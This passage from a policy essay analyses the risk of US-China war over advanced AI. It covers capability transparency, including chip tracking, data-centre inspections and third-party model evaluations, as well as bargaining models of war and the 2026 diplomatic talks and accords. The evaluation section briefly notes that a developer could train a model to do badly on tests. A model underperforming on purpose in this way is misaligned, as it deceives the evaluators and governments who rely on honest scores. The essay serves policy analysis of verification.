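China's leaders may not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests they might let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to use faster, in which case stealing American research would make more sense than destroying it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

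*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats China as able to follow technical developments inside American projects, because the projects are not secure enough to keep it out. If so, Chinese leaders' fears would roughly match the real danger. But IAPS also notes that more influential figures in China than in America appear to doubt that larger language models will lead to superintelligence. Those who doubt it have less reason to panic over a new American model, though they may also be slow to notice if they are wrong.

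Uncertainty can also encourage caution. A leader who does not know how close the rival is, whether sabotage would work or how the rival would respond may prefer to gather more information, as the government in the example did when waiting had little downside. MIRI concludes that deep uncertainty can make leaders either avoid a gamble or assume the worst. American presidents' restraint during the missile gap is an example of caution.

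Mueller, Burdette and two RAND colleagues gave their overall view in the title of a July 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Their judgment and Burdette and Demelash's low estimate are the best available assessments by specialists in the causes of war. However, both rest on theory and historical comparison, because nobody has data on AGI races, and both predate the acceleration of 2026. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, the danger should rise if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first.

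The absence of open attacks so far is hard to interpret. MIRI asks why states are not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. Leaders may not yet think the stakes justify it. Some sabotage may also have already happened without outsiders noticing, since even the owner of a training run that a foreign agency had secretly corrupted could mistake the damage for an ordinary technical failure.

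## Making AI capability visible to a rival

Governments can learn about a rival's AI from spies, satellites and public tests, but the rival can also choose to show them some of what it has or let outsiders check. This could correct some of the errors that lead to misjudgement. However, each measure gives information about only some of the steps between a state's AI models and its odds of victory, and some measures would also help an attacker.

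### What each measure would reveal

| Measure | What the rival would learn | Question it helps to answer | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared and inspected data centres | How many chips a state has, of what type and where | What the state could have built | The algorithms, and what the chips are running |
| Chip tracking | Whether exported chips are where the buyer said they would be | What the buyer could have built | Chips the buyer's country makes itself |
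| Notice of large training runs | That a developer is starting a run above an agreed size | What the state will soon have built | Smaller runs, and how good the model turns out to be |
| Shared or third-party evaluations | How named models score on agreed tests | What the systems can do and how far apart they are | Models that the developer does not submit |
| Incident reports | That a model did something serious and unplanned | What one model can do, in one case | Abilities that have caused no incident |
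| Leader-level channels | What the other government says it intends | None directly | Nearly everything about capability |

None of these measures would show how much military advantage a gap in AI capability gives or who would win a war. To show that, a state would have to demonstrate its forces in front of its rival, which would also show the rival what to prepare for.

Washington would learn much more from chip tracking than Beijing would. A tracked chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip sold to Singapore that answers a server there in that time cannot be in mainland China. This would help Washington estimate how many chips are smuggled, but it would reveal nothing about Huawei's chips, and Beijing would learn nothing about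 American data centres.

A rule requiring notice of training runs needs a compute threshold, and developers can stay below it. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A much lower one would catch them, but also many runs of no interest to a rival.

### Inspecting a declared data centre

A state could declare each of its large data centres and the number and type of chips in each. Inspectors could then visit and read the serial numbers of chips chosen at random. If 2 per cent of a site's 100,000 declared chips were not as described, a sample of 150 would include at least one of those about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors could also check whether the site's electricity use matched the declared chips.

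The simplest way to cheat is to leave a site off the list, because sampling at declared sites won't find it. Suppose Beijing declared 2.8 million H100 equivalents, ChinaTalk's central estimate, and inspectors confirmed them all. The low end of the estimate would rise from 1.8 million to 2.8 million, but the high end would stay at 4.8 million unless inspectors could also rule out undeclared sites. Other governments would also have to declare the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or elsewhere abroad.

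Even a complete count of chips would not show what they were being used for. Inspectors could ask a developer to log each training run, then repeat randomly chosen parts themselves and compare the results with the log. This could expose a false log, but the inspectors would need the training data and code, which are among the things a developer most wants to protect.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts on both sides can confirm. They give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep its SS-25s, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons, because they carried different arrangements of warheads.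 Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

### Testing a model on a rival's behalf

An independent evaluator could give a rival more direct information than a chip count does. The process might work like this:

1. The two governments agree on an evaluator, which keeps its tests secret so that developers cannot train on them.
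2. The evaluator runs the tests on the developer's own machines, so the weights never leave the building.
3. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model.
4. It gives the rival the scores and the fingerprint.

The evaluator could recheck the fingerprint on a later visit to see whether the developer was still using the same model. Both governments would also have scores on the same scale, so they would no longer disagree merely because they had used different tests.

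A developer could still cheat by submitting its second-best model, training a model to do badly on the tests, or retraining it after the evaluator had left. It could also withhold the tools and computing power that help the model most. The fingerprint shows which model the evaluator tested, but not whether the developer has a better one. If Anthropic had submitted only its released models in August 2026, the evaluator would have known nothing about Model 2.

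Combining the two measures would make cheating harder. If inspectors knew how much compute a developer had, they could ask whether the submitted models accounted for it. But developers also use a lot of compute for experiments and serving customers, so a hidden training run might not stand out.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can study unreleased models when a company cooperates. But a company that withheld key evidence from the American public is unlikely to share it with the Chinese government.

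### Why inspection can reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that any agreement to limit weapons needs enough transparency for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that an inspected state becomes easier to attack. If detecting cheating takes more transparency than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would gain from one. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspectors looking for banned weapons could also learn things that would help an attacker.

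Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it combines two features. Its military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. But AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection exposes much more than the activity being inspected.

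Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it has a narrower range of uses. Officials from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit a power plant without learning much about the host country's conventional forces. To check what a general AI model is for, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the state uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to such models.

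Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some of the methods would limit what an inspector learns. For example, a sealed device could do the checking and report only whether the state had complied. Each side would then have to trust a device that the other might have tampered with.

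The dead zone is also a stronger objection to limiting AI than to sharing information about it. An inspector has to see how a state's armed forces work to prove that the state is not using a model for military purposes, while an evaluator only needs permission to run a test and report the score. Two governments that could never verify a ban might still be able to exchange a few reliable scores, although these would reveal little about military use.

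Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that sharing technology and showing how it is developing may reduce a rival's suspicion, but also tends to improve the rival's ability to attack. A complete list of data centres, for example, would also give the rival a list of targets. A government that expects its attack to work needs less certainty about the danger before it strikes.

### A cartel of states and companies

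Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form what they call a cartel, which would make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI but would not limit AI itself. Its members might agree to put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and make their decisions easier for people to interpret. Members would audit one another's military systems and share military AI only with countries that followed the rules.

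They find the history of rockets encouraging. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while the space launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. The two governments made these choices for other reasons, but the differences let observers easily tell missiles from space launchers.

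Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are large customers for AI and could create a similar incentive by buying only from companies that followed the cartel's rules.

States would still be tempted to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the temptation would be small enough if no state could keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from one, and if reaching AGI first did not let a state eliminate its adversaries. The rules must also not expose company secrets if that would weaken a member's wider position.

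These conditions make the cartel most feasible when the danger is smallest. Leaders have the strongest reason both to want reliable information about a rival and to cheat when they think a lead of a few months could be decisive. In 2026, American companies showed that they can hold much stronger models than outsiders can test, at least for some months, though this does not prove that AI leads are decisive.

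The cartel would also provide only partial information about military power. A watermark could help an inspector identify a drone's software as military, but it would not show how well the drone fights.

### When better information makes war more likely

When two governments risk war because they disagree about who would win, shared evidence can restore the bargaining range. In the earlier example, state A put its chance of winning at 0.70 and state B put A's chance at 0.45. With costs of 0.10 each, no settlement suited both. Suppose a joint evaluation moved the two estimates to 0.62 and 0.50. A would then accept 0.52 or more and B would concede up to 0.60, so they could settle even though their estimates still differed.

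The same openness can be dangerous when a government fears a rival's future strength. Delaney expects that more common knowledge about frontier AI would probably reduce the chance of war, but warns that learning more about a rival could make a country more worried.

The earlier figures for a preventive attack show how openness can make an attack more likely. A government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is close to a decisive advantage, but it will attack only if the chance is above 40 per cent, so it holds back. If the rival then opens its project to a perfectly accurate inspection, there is a 30 per cent chance that the inspectors will confirm the danger and the government will attack, up from zero without the inspection.

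At the higher stakes in that example, the threshold was 27 per cent, so the government would have attacked on suspicion alone. The same inspection would reduce the chance of an attack from 100 per cent to 30. Openness therefore helps most when a rival is already inclined to attack, but it does the most harm when uncertainty is holding the rival back. If preventive war over AI is unlikely now, as Burdette and Demelash judge, the United States and China may be closer to the second case. Proof of a large and growing American lead could then alarm Beijing more than the current rumours do.

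If a state refuses inspections, its rival may conclude that it is hiding something alarming, since a state with nothing alarming to hide has the most reason to invite inspectors. But companies also refuse inspections to protect trade secrets, and the rival cannot easily tell which reason applies.

Governments can also be uncertain about their own strength, and private tests can create a disagreement. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) model one state making an offer and another either accepting it or fighting. Before the offer, the second state can pay to learn its own strength, for instance through a military exercise, and the first state cannot see whether it has done so.

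Suppose the second state's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65, and war costs each side 0.10 of the prize. In this model, the risk of war depends on the cost of the secret test:

| Cost of the test, as a share of the prize | How often the state runs it | Offer it receives | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.017 | Always | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.03 | 90% of the time | 0.42 | 40% |
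| Above about 0.038 | Never | 0.40 | 0% |

If the test is too expensive to run, neither side knows how strong the second state is. The second state expects 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 from a war, so it accepts an offer of 0.40. If the test is cheap, the other side expects the second state to have run it and offers a little more, but if the second state has learned that it is strong, it may still prefer to fight.

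The risk of war is highest when a test of military AI has an intermediate cost. When the test costs more, the state tests slightly less often, which lowers the risk, but its rival also makes a less generous offer, which raises the risk by more. If simulations made a previously unaffordable test moderately cheap, the risk of war in this example could rise from zero to 40 per cent.

Gibilisco and colleagues find that private tests can make war less likely when a state is very uncertain about its strength and war would do little damage. The state may discover that it is weak and accept an offer it would otherwise have refused. Even so, they find that more uncertainty about relative military power leads to more war overall.

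In this model, war would never happen if both states saw the result of the test, because the first state could always make an acceptable offer. Some historical evidence suggests that shared results help. Gibilisco and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of gunpowder artillery in the 15th century. Uncertainty about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict at first, but conflict declined after later battles showed everyone what they could do. A joint evaluation would bring the two states' beliefs closer together with far less destruction than a battle, although they would learn less from it about performance in battle.

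### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China began building an official channel on AI in 2026. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up further talks, according to CNAS. In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls.

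Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two statements are almost the same, except that the American one uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence".

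The announcements left most details open. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked who would be at each end of the channel, and whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash. As of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

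Two days later the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and said that AI must always stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

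Bessent then said, more specifically, that the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the meeting included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Neither country has described a way to verify the agreement, which would not show either one how capable the other's systems are.

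The incident channel could help more in a crisis. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington could explain what happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had attacked on purpose could tell the same story. An honest report would also reveal a little about capability, because it would show that some model could break in.

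Bessent had also said before Shenzhen that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That exchange may be the most useful part of the talks for measuring the gap. If both sides used similar tests, they would be less likely to reach different conclusions about the same public model, though the exchange would not give either side the other's scores.

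Neither government seems close to allowing inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. If so, a convincing Chinese breakthrough could make the talks harder when accurate information mattered most. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures. These measures, of which the incident channel is a modest example, reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

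### Audits, government reviews and the Manchester Compact

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to control its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

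The accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

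Beijing will probably learn little from these audits. The auditors will examine whether a company's controls work, not how far its models are ahead of China's, and they will report to the company's own board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not specify a single testing method, so even published results might be hard to compare. No Chinese company has signed the accord.

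A separate arrangement could help American officials judge their own country's AI strength. An order that Trump signed on 2 June lets companies submit their most powerful models to the government for review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). But these reviews are voluntary, and they would presumably not cover a model that a company never intends to release.

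The government has kept the rules for these reviews confidential. In September a group of AI policy advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to urge Trump to publish them. The White House had earlier declined to say whether it would, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Secret reviews make American estimates more accurate, but they also give Washington knowledge that Beijing lacks, which could widen the disagreement between the two governments.

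On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

Disclosure and independent checks could give rivals usable information if the compact required companies to report what their unreleased models can do and let other governments see the results. It is still only a proposal, and it would matter little for the gap between the United States and China unless both joined. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.
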